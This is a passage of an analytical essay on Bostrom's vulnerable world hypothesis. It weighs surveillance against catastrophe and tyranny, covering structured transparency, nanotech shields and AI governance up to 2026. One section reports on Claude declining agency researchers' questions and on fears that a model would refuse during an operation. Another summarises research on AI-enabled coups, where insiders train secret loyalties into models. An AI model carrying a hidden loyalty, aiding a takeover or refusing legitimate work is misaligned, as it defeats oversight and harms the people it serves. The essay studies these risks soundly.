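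However, farm subsidies survive because farmers want them, and hardly anyone wants a terrorist to destroy a city. Bostrom can also reply that he was describing effective government and never claimed that every powerful government would be effective. This reply protects his argument but makes it less useful, since nobody has explained how to ensure that a world government would be effective.

Other critics object even to a system that well-meaning people run with democratic approval. People who knew that someone was always watching might stop exploring unpopular ideas. Governments might also neglect vaccines, shelters and other defences if the system appeared to work, which would make its first failure much worse. A government could guard against this by paying for several kinds of defence, though it might find the spending hard to justify after thirty years without a disaster.

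These critics also note that causing a catastrophe already seems fairly easy and that some people would like to, yet it hasn't happened. It may be harder than it looks, the people who want to do it may be less competent than others fear, or existing precautions may work better than they seem to. Any of these would suggest that the illustration exaggerates the danger. But the critics accept that the means have not existed for very long, so a few decades without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the coming centuries.

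### Can surveillance protect liberty?

Nielsen takes Bostrom's hypothesis more seriously than most of the critics do. He asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", or simple and cheap ways to cause a catastrophe, and thinks people might be unable to guess the answer before they understand the science. He imagines a planet with carbon dioxide air and magnesium sand, each grain thinly coated with a protective layer. Nobody there would ever have seen a fire. Once chemists understood combustion, anybody with a little oxygen and a strong spark might burn the whole surface. Nielsen has not checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable for centuries without suspecting it.

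He questions the assumption that surveillance strong enough to prevent such a disaster must be oppressive. He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, yet he thinks that Apple, Google and the NSA have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have now. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, some of them mathematical. He is optimistic because designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements, since secret police forces have rarely had outside oversight or competition.

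Nielsen offers no design and suspects there may be better solutions. His comparison with the Stasi also has a simpler explanation. Apple can't imprison anyone, and Americans can sue it or buy another phone. In Xinjiang, where people can do neither, the police have used ordinary phones to help decide whom to detain. The difference seems to come less from the technology than from courts and competition, and a system for monitoring the whole world would have no competitors.

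### Caplan and permanent tyranny

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, the American economist Bryan Caplan had considered what might happen without them. He began by observing that the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long. Nazi Germany ended when it lost a war. Others changed when their leader died, as he noted in a summary on the economics site Econlib (2005). The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

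Future technology and politics could remove each of these limits. A world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it, and its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with or escape to. Surveillance could expose conspirators before they acted. If medicine greatly extended life, the dictator might not need a successor. Bostrom's remedies for a vulnerable world would provide both the world government and the surveillance, and many enthusiasts expect molecular manufacturing to help extend life.

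Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He called this guesswork when Econlib (2008) published it. If the risk is spread evenly, it is about 0.5% per century.

Caplan's warning about remedies matters more than his number. He argued that people who want a world government to protect them from other catastrophes could be preparing the way for a worse one, and he took the history of totalitarianism as a reason for moderation and inaction. But inaction is safe only if the other catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who believed there was a 10% chance of extinction this century would have good reason to accept a 0.5% risk of tyranny to avoid it.

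North Korea suggests that tyranny may last more easily than Caplan thought. Its regime has had neither advanced technology nor a world government, yet it has survived the deaths of two leaders and more than seventy years beside a rival that is now much richer and freer. If so, adding modern surveillance to a single country is also more dangerous than his argument implies, although the rest of the world would at least remain outside that country's rule.

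### Comparing the two risks

If only these two dangers counted, preventive policing would be worthwhile when:

c × D > t × L

In this inequality, c is the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, t is the increase in the chance of a lasting tyranny, and D and L are how bad the catastrophe and the tyranny would be. It leaves out the everyday drawbacks of being watched, which would count against policing, and any reduction in ordinary crime, which would count in its favour.

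The table starts with a system that lowers the chance of catastrophe this century from 10% to 4% and raises the chance of lasting tyranny from 1% to 5%. These numbers are invented.

| Case | Catastrophe prevented (points) | Tyranny added (points) | Badness of tyranny, with catastrophe as 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 > 4, for policing |
| Police are half as effective | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 < 4, against |
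| Takeover is more likely | 6 | 7 | 1 | 6 < 7, against |
| Tyranny is twice as bad | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 < 8, against |
| Takeover is more likely but half as bad | 6 | 7 | 0.5 | 6 > 3.5, for policing |

None of these changes is extreme, since experts could easily disagree by a factor of two about any of the figures. The inequality therefore can't settle what a government should do, but it does show what a supporter of surveillance has to defend besides the claim that a nanoweapon would be terrible.

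Whether tyranny would be worse than the catastrophe it prevents also depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. A thousand-year tyranny might well be worse than a catastrophe that killed 15% of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, because the survivors might recover within a century or two. But most people would probably prefer the tyranny to human extinction.

Bostrom's reply that a careful early system might prevent a worse one changes t. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an attack this century frightens governments into building an emergency system, and a 30% chance that such a system becomes a lasting tyranny. Doing nothing then carries a 6% risk of tyranny by this route. If a careful system had a 4% risk of becoming a tyranny itself and made the emergency one unnecessary, it would reduce the risks of both attack and tyranny, so even someone who cared only about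 tyranny should want it.

The result reverses if the careful system is less reliable. Suppose attacks still got through half as often, a 10% chance, and in half of those cases a frightened government permanently removed the safeguards. That would add five percentage points to the system's own 4%, for a total of 9%, which is worse than doing nothing. The strength of Bostrom's reply therefore depends on how well the safeguards would survive an attack the system failed to stop.

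A temporary system might avoid some of the danger. If people needed intensive surveillance only for the twenty years it took to build defences, a law could require the government to dismantle it afterwards. But the same government would probably decide whether the defences were ready.

### What molecular manufacturing would do to surveillance

Cheap factories would also change the tools of surveillance. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) asked whether molecular manufacturing would be good for humanity overall. They weighed its likely effects on wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, artificial intelligence and space travel, without quantifying them. They expected benefits in most of these areas but called the effect of surveillance ambiguous.

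Tiny, inexpensive sensors could find weapons that are now easy to hide. Umbrello and Baum hope for "deterrence by denial", in which terrorists give up because they expect to fail. This might work on some people whom punishment can't deter, since someone willing to die for a cause may not want to die in a failed attack. Citizens could also use the sensors to watch officials, as they already do when they film the police.

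The same sensors would also let an oppressive government put hidden cameras everywhere. Umbrello and Baum describe an earlier scenario in which a government makes millions of disguised devices to spy abroad and later uses them at home in the name of security. Like Caplan, they consider an oppressive world government the worst case. They also report Caplan's view that hostile groups would be unlikely to take over the world with molecular manufacturing as long as enough others had it too.

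They put the military uses of surveillance under a separate heading to avoid counting them twice. There they tentatively expected a net benefit, partly because few groups want to destroy the world and better sensors would make those groups easier to find. Their uncertainty about surveillance therefore mainly concerns how governments would use it domestically.

Laws would affect whether preventive policing lowered the risk. Umbrello and Baum cite *Kyllo v. United States*, a 2001 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to examine a private home with a thermal camera. Waste heat might be one of the few signs of a nanofactory detectable from outside a house, but American police could not lawfully scan whole streets for it unless the law or its interpretation changed.

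### Reporting the weapon and nothing else

Bostrom hoped that structured transparency could reduce the danger of misuse. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) set out what this would involve in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. Their simplest example is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can reveal that a suitcase contains explosives without revealing anything else about its contents.

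A camera is much worse at revealing only what the police need to know, because it also records everything else in the room. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. They also describe a copy problem, where anyone who receives information can usually reuse it, and a recursive oversight problem, where an overseer who prevents misuse must know enough to misuse the information too.

They divide structured transparency into five parts. The table's last column applies each part to an imagined monitor that would sit inside a nanofactory and check every design before the factory built it.

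| Part | What it requires | In a nanofactory |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People who process the information can't read it | A computer checks the design while it remains encrypted |
| Output privacy | People who receive the result can't work out the rest | The police learn that a design is a weapon, but nothing about the owner's other designs |
| Input verification | The recipient can confirm where the information came from | The factory proves that it will build the same design it submitted |
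| Output verification | The recipient can confirm that the processing was correct | Inspectors can prove that the computer ran the agreed test |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake has a guarantee that the rules will hold | Several independent bodies must agree before anyone changes the list of weapons |

Cryptographers have ways to do some of this. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, without decrypting it, and produce an encrypted answer. Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations jointly calculate a result without showing each other their information. Trask and colleagues noted in 2020 that the first needs heavy computation even for simple tasks, while the second needs many messages. Either would be far easier to use on one design file than on continuous video of eight billion people.

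This approach could greatly reduce casual snooping, and it improves on the Open Source Sensing project because even the system's operators would not see most of the data. But it depends on a low rate of false alarms. If each alarm revealed someone's recordings, and the system raised 8.2 million false alarms a day, strangers would eventually see inside almost everyone's home. The nanofactory monitor would also miss any factory built without a monitor.

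Somebody could override the system through flow governance. If five of seven bodies had to approve a change, a government that controlled five of them could add banned books to the list of weapons, and the encryption would then help it search for books. A government could also leave the official system alone and install ordinary cameras beside it. Trask and colleagues deliberately do not address which information people ought to share. They also warn that better privacy can make a system less accountable, since outsiders may find it harder to discover what the system is doing.

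The usual answer is to appoint more overseers. Transpolitica's *Trustable monitoring*, part of a futurist book on technological risks, recommends that a separate body watch the people who look for weapons of mass destruction, under the supervision of elected politicians, courts and the press. Its example is MI5, the British security service, which answers to its own managers, an independent commissioner and a committee of Parliament. But it says some methods would have to stay secret, because plotters would otherwise avoid them. The press couldn't criticise methods it didn't know about, and a ruling party with a large majority could replace the other overseers.

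### Shields that watch each other

The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* describes two traps. In one, technology becomes so cheap that a small group can kill everyone. In the other, people create a world government to prevent this, and its collapse or corruption destroys civilisation. To avoid both, it proposes a "multipolar" version of Drexler's active shield, in which many independent parties run parts of the defence and no one controls the whole.

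It would work like this:

1. Sensors around the world collect encrypted information about dangerous technologies.
2. Programs look for signs of an attack that all the parties have agreed on in advance. They reveal information to humans only when they find one.
3. Robots stop the attack.
4. Each part of the shield monitors the others. If one part attacks someone without justification, the rest combine to shut it down.

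The designs and rules would be public, and every armed robot would carry a recorder. The institute suggests releasing the recordings after twenty years at first and negotiating a shorter delay later.

The fourth step matters most. If five equally strong countries each ran a fifth of the shield, one that turned on the others would face four times its strength. But if three joined together, they could overpower the other two and share control of the world. The safeguard therefore requires that no country be much stronger than the rest and that no majority ever see an advantage in joining together. The institute acknowledges that the United States and China would have to give up considerable military power to reach this balance, but doesn't explain why they would.

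An illegal attack is also easier to notice than an illegal leak. Other parties may have sensors that record a robot shooting someone, but nothing visible happens when one party secretly decrypts a politician's conversations. The institute hopes that zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, could show that each party was following the rules. Such a proof could cover the official programs but could not show that nobody had attached a second sensor.

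Building the shield could start a war, because a country that expected a rival to finish first might attack while it still could. The institute says it has "no simple answer" to this. It also doubts that homes could remain private, since a small building might hold enough equipment to make a great many weapons, and it fears that an active shield would be "itself a permanent military takeover". It still argues for trying, on the grounds that automatic surveillance and enforcement are probably coming and that a system with imperfect internal controls would be better than one with none.

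A government might reject such controls before they are used, as the institute's own historical example shows. William Binney, a senior official at the NSA, worked on a prototype called ThinThread, which would have kept information about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause to suspect them of a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections.

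## 2023 to 2026: The same argument in AI governance

People who work on AI policy now face a version of Bostrom's problem. If anyone could run an AI system capable of coaching a beginner through making a weapon of mass destruction, a small group would no longer need its own experts. AI would also make Bostrom's remedy more practical, because computers could examine recordings that no police force has enough people to watch.

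### Surveillance as a research question

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) asked how surveillance might prevent harm if many people had access to advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit whose researchers think advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction unless governments restrict it. Their paper lists about 400 research questions under four scenarios. Surveillance comes up in the "Light-Touch" scenario, in which governments mostly leave AI companies alone and terrorists eventually obtain powerful systems.

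Like Freitas and Bostrom, Barnett and Scher think deterrence fails against suicidal terrorists, so defenders would have to block each weapon separately. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up defensive technologies for this purpose. Barnett and Scher doubt that defences could keep up in every field, since biological weapons seem much easier to make than to stop. They therefore ask under what conditions surveillance could work, what it would need to monitor, and how designers could keep the risk of abuse low.

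They don't recommend watching the population. They consider the whole Light-Touch scenario extremely unsafe and would prefer governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt frontier AI development everywhere. That would also require monitoring, but mainly of computer chips.

Their most original suggestion is to use AI systems as monitors and wipe the systems' memories. A human guard who sees a love letter in a recording will remember it, but an AI monitor could report whether the recording showed a weapon and then erase everything else. This would be a form of structured transparency.

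Somebody would still have to confirm that the operators had erased the memory and kept no copy of the recording. Erasure would also make mistakes hard to investigate. Someone the monitor had wrongly reported could not find out why, and after a successful attack nobody could learn what the monitor had missed. Independent auditors could keep a small random sample of recordings, though this would reduce privacy somewhat.

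The proposal also fits badly with Barnett and Scher's main worry, that developers have no robust way to steer advanced AI. If that is right, it would be rash to give such a system access to everyone's private life and let it call the police. A simpler program would be safer to trust but probably easier for an attacker to fool.

### Has AI created a Type-1 vulnerability?

The case for any of this is stronger if AI has already created a Type-1 vulnerability by making mass destruction easy for small groups. Most of the concern is about biology, where the materials are fairly easy to get and practical skill has been one of the main obstacles. An AI system that could replace years of laboratory training would partly remove that obstacle.

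The most direct evidence is a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, published in February 2026 by researchers at Active Site, a group that studies biological risks from AI. All the participants could use the internet, and about half could also use AI models from mid-2025. Over eight weeks, they attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

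Four of the 77 people with AI completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.6 times.

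This result is somewhat reassuring about beginners using 2025 models. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect on completion. If AI had doubled the true completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The participants were also novices, and a trained biologist might know better what to ask. No comparable trial has tested 2026 models.

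For newer models, outsiders depend largely on system cards, the documents in which developers describe their own safety tests. In June 2026 Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company reported that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Developers have an obvious interest in the outcome of such judgements. Their testers also have to stop well short of making a weapon, so they must guess how much a model's good answers would help someone in a laboratory.

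A danger from well-resourced attackers would be serious, but it isn't a Type-1 vulnerability in Bostrom's sense, because most individuals and small groups are not well resourced. The evidence so far does not show that AI has made mass destruction easy, but it can't rule out that the next few models will. A trial takes eight weeks to run and months to publish, and by then developers have usually replaced the models it tested.

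The danger is more remote with nanoweapons. An AI system might help design a nanofactory or recognise why a reaction had failed, and so give governments less warning. But somebody would have to build the machine, and the researchers in Ottawa are still adding carbon to silicon two atoms at a time.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against restricting AI on these grounds. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and governments adapt slowly to inventions. On that view, people would have time to notice harms and respond to them.

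Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call non-proliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. The knowledge needed to build a model spreads and the cost falls, so the authorities would have to keep tightening the restrictions. If the restrictions worked, a handful of companies would control the technology, and one theft or mistake at any of them could affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient enough to withstand misuse.

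They point out that a model often can't determine what a request is for. An honest salesman and a fraudster might use the same persuasive email, but an email provider can still filter out the fraud. A biological attacker needs more than advice, and companies that make DNA to order can screen what they sell. Vaccines and clean indoor air would protect people even from an attacker who got past the screening.

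This works well for frequent, small harms. Email filters are good largely because engineers have learned from billions of fraudulent messages, and each failure costs someone some money. If a replicator consumed the biosphere, there would be no second chance to improve the defences. Barnett and Scher's doubts about defence are strongest for weapons of this kind, and Narayanan and Kapoor's answer depends on their expectation that nothing so sudden will happen.

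The two positions overlap more than they seem to. Barnett and Scher suggest monitoring DNA synthesis to reduce some biological risks with few drawbacks. A supporter of resilience could easily agree, since the screening applies only to a few companies and their orders. The two sides mainly disagree about what to do if such measures aren't enough.

### Watching chips, customers or everybody

"AI monitoring" can mean watching computer chips, watching the people who use AI services, or using AI to watch the whole population. These have very different consequences for liberty.

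| What the authorities monitor | What they observe | Whom it affects | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Who has large numbers of advanced chips, where the chips are, and perhaps what kind of model they are training | Chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers | Smuggled chips, and models that people have already downloaded |
| Customers of AI services | Names, payments and what people ask the AI | Everyone who uses the service | Anyone running a downloaded model on their own computer |
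| The whole population | Movements, conversations and physical actions | Everybody | Preparations that look like ordinary activity |

Chips are to AI roughly what enriched uranium is to nuclear weapons. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make and which need large buildings and a great deal of electricity. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might check that nobody was secretly training a forbidden model:

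1. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns during training.
2. The developer would keep records of how it had trained the model.
3. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that the records accounted for the snapshots.
4. Authorities would track sales of chips so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

Home computers would be exempt, and developers could keep their data confidential. Inspectors would learn about a company's training runs but not about ordinary people's daily activities.

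Governments have adopted only small parts of this. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that American lawmakers circulated provisions from the Chip Security Act, a bill to make exported chips report their location, for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Nvidia, the leading chip maker, announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify its chips' locations. A location check would show that a chip had been smuggled, but not what it was computing.

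Enforcement has been uneven even with so few companies to watch. Lau and colleagues describe how US Commerce Department officials spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the officials, the case passed to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist only in November 2026, after newspapers had reported on the company. It also took until that month to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries.

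Chip monitoring would also become less effective if developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips. And it does nothing about models already released, since running a model takes far less equipment than training it.

The next option is to monitor customers. Barnett and Scher mention "Know Your Customer" rules, which require banks to verify their clients' identities. An AI company could check identities before giving access to its most capable models and look for requests that suggest someone is making a weapon. This would intrude on privacy much more than counting chips, because people ask AI systems about their illnesses, marriages and political opinions. A rule limited to advanced biology would expose fewer people than one that covered every conversation.

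AI companies may know less about their users than such rules would require. According to *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), an article on the partisan website Freedom Bunker, the US government ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreigners from two models, and the company blocked everyone because it could not check its users' citizenship. If that account is right, enforcing such an order without blocking everyone would require the company to collect identity documents from millions of people.

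Neither chip inspectors nor AI companies could find someone who used a downloaded model and a home laboratory. Only surveillance of the population could, as with the unregistered nanofactory, and AI has changed how feasible that surveillance is.

### Sixteen billion viewers

If all 8.2 billion people on Earth wore Bostrom's "freedom tag" for the 16 hours a day they were awake, the tags would record about 131 billion hours a day. Watching all of it in eight-hour shifts would take more than 16 billion human viewers, twice the world's population.

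This shortage of watchers has protected people from every government so far, including those that ignored their own laws. AI could end the shortage. In the earlier illustration, about 85,000 officers could do the human part of the work if they spent five minutes on each alarm.

The computing might be affordable too. If a program could examine an hour of recording for one cent, watching a person for a year would cost about $58, less than half of the $140 that Bostrom allowed for the whole system. At ten cents an hour, it would cost $584, about four times his budget. Operators could save money by using a cheap program to discard uneventful hours and a better one to examine the rest.

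Governments can benefit from this without putting cameras on everyone. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) describes how American agencies buy commercial data brokers' records of people's locations, web browsing and purchases. Older software could link these records when they shared a name or a telephone number. A language model can also read unsorted reports, posts and transcripts, and can sometimes identify an anonymous writer from style and content. An analyst could ask it who in a set of records was likely to join a protest.

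During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to spy on civil rights groups and opponents of the war, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 files per agent. In September 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, gave a company a $125 million contract to monitor a million people and spot possible crime or fraud before it happened, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. That is $125 a person, close to Bostrom's figure if the money covers one year. ICE has not said how much of the work AI will do.

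The contract is for a modest form of preventive policing, unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. ICE's parent department forbids the improper use of AI for large-scale monitoring or for predicting people's behaviour, but its chief AI officer can waive the ban. A civil liberties lawyer quoted by FedScoop objects that these waivers require no independent review, expiry date or notice to Congress.

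Cheap AI analysis is not always accurate. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20% to 60%. Newer models may be better calibrated, but the analysts who read their answers may still be biased toward acting on warnings, because they expect more blame for ignoring a true warning than for acting on a false one. In that case, officers would not clear most alarms after a five-minute look, and many more innocent people would be put on watchlists or visited by police than the illustration implies.

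### Rulers who need fewer people

Dictators have always depended on other people to spy, make arrests and shoot. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argue that AI could end this dependence. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse to carry out a coup, or leak the plan. If AI systems replaced them, a few leaders might be able to seize power without anyone else's help.

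The three researchers describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might replace officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company might train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a takeover. The researchers recommend that developers make AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that several parties share oversight of the most powerful models.

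Surveillance makes the problem worse because it helps a ruler find opponents before they can organise. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI surveillance was giving states more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them. They considered such shifts in power a possible risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself.

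A monitoring system that ran on AI would have far fewer employees who could expose it, as Snowden did, or hold back from using force, as East German officials did. Wiping the monitors' memories would protect people's privacy from curious staff but would also remove witnesses to any abuse. A tyranny that needed so few willing helpers might be much harder to overthrow, which increases the danger of lock-in.

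Barnett and Scher are unsure whether having many AI developers would help to spread power, since someone trying to seize it could still use methods such as extortion. In their judgement, the risk of a bad lock-in is high if the United States runs a single national AI project, and medium under the Light-Touch scenario. They also rate it as medium under the halt they propose, so they do not consider their favoured solution safe in this respect.

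### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute in the United States has tested whether an AI company can prevent its product from being used for domestic surveillance. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported in February that the department wanted both restrictions removed so it could use Claude "for any lawful purpose".

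Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He argued that some of this surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. The government could already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine records that looked harmless individually into a picture of anyone's life.

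The department's chief technology officer replied that no special restriction was necessary because the law already forbade mass surveillance of Americans. But the two sides were using the term differently, since the government, according to Just Security, does not count buying commercial data as surveillance. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) pointed out that because Congress has set so few limits, permission to do anything legal gives the department very wide discretion.

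The disagreement seems to have been fairly narrow in practice. The Spokesman-Review, citing the *New York Times*, reported that Anthropic had agreed to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the main American law on electronic eavesdropping, but balked at analysing bulk commercial data on Americans. *Government AI is coming for your data*, an article from the American privacy group EPIC, says this included location and browsing data.

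In March the department declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain and barred the company's products from its contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under another law.

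Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the appeals court's reasoning. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation and people would die as a result. To the majority, it did not matter that Anthropic meant no harm, but the dissenting judge thought the law required a hostile motive.

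The ruling is a problem for Forethought's proposal. Davidson and his colleagues want AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, as a conscientious soldier would, while the department treated the possibility of refusal as a defect. Its worry is reasonable on a battlefield, where a model might refuse a legitimate order by mistake. But a government that excludes every system capable of refusing will be left with systems that could help in a coup.

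By November the Defense Department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. The company had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court not to (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing, but bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

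Whatever the court decides, one company's refusal protects people only if its competitors refuse too. In May the department announced deals with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance. If the ban uses the government's definition, it may not cover purchased data.

Contracts are also a weak safeguard because they let military officials and a company decide people's privacy behind closed doors. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation raised this objection in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, although he welcomed the August ruling. He wanted Congress to pass a law. Foreigners would need further protection, since Anthropic's restriction covered only domestic surveillance. Tech Policy Press'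 *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* notes that no binding and enforceable international commitment limits what the United States may do to them with AI. If one country ran a worldwide system like the one Bostrom described, most of the people it watched would be foreigners.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's location history from a phone company, and in June 2026 it extended the rule to short periods. Government agencies maintain that the rule does not apply when they buy such data. A bill to close this gap passed the House of Representatives in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up.

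The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and, according to Lau and colleagues, plan to investigate how federal agencies use AI for surveillance. Freedom Bunker quotes David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI until March, as predicting that Democratic plans to approve AI models before release will lead to a "surveillance and censorship state". Approving models is very different from watching citizens, and Sacks's prediction assumes that regulators would use their power to control what the models can say. But Just Security warns that the Trump administration could turn military AI on its critics, so people on both sides fear that their opponents will misuse whatever powers they inherit.
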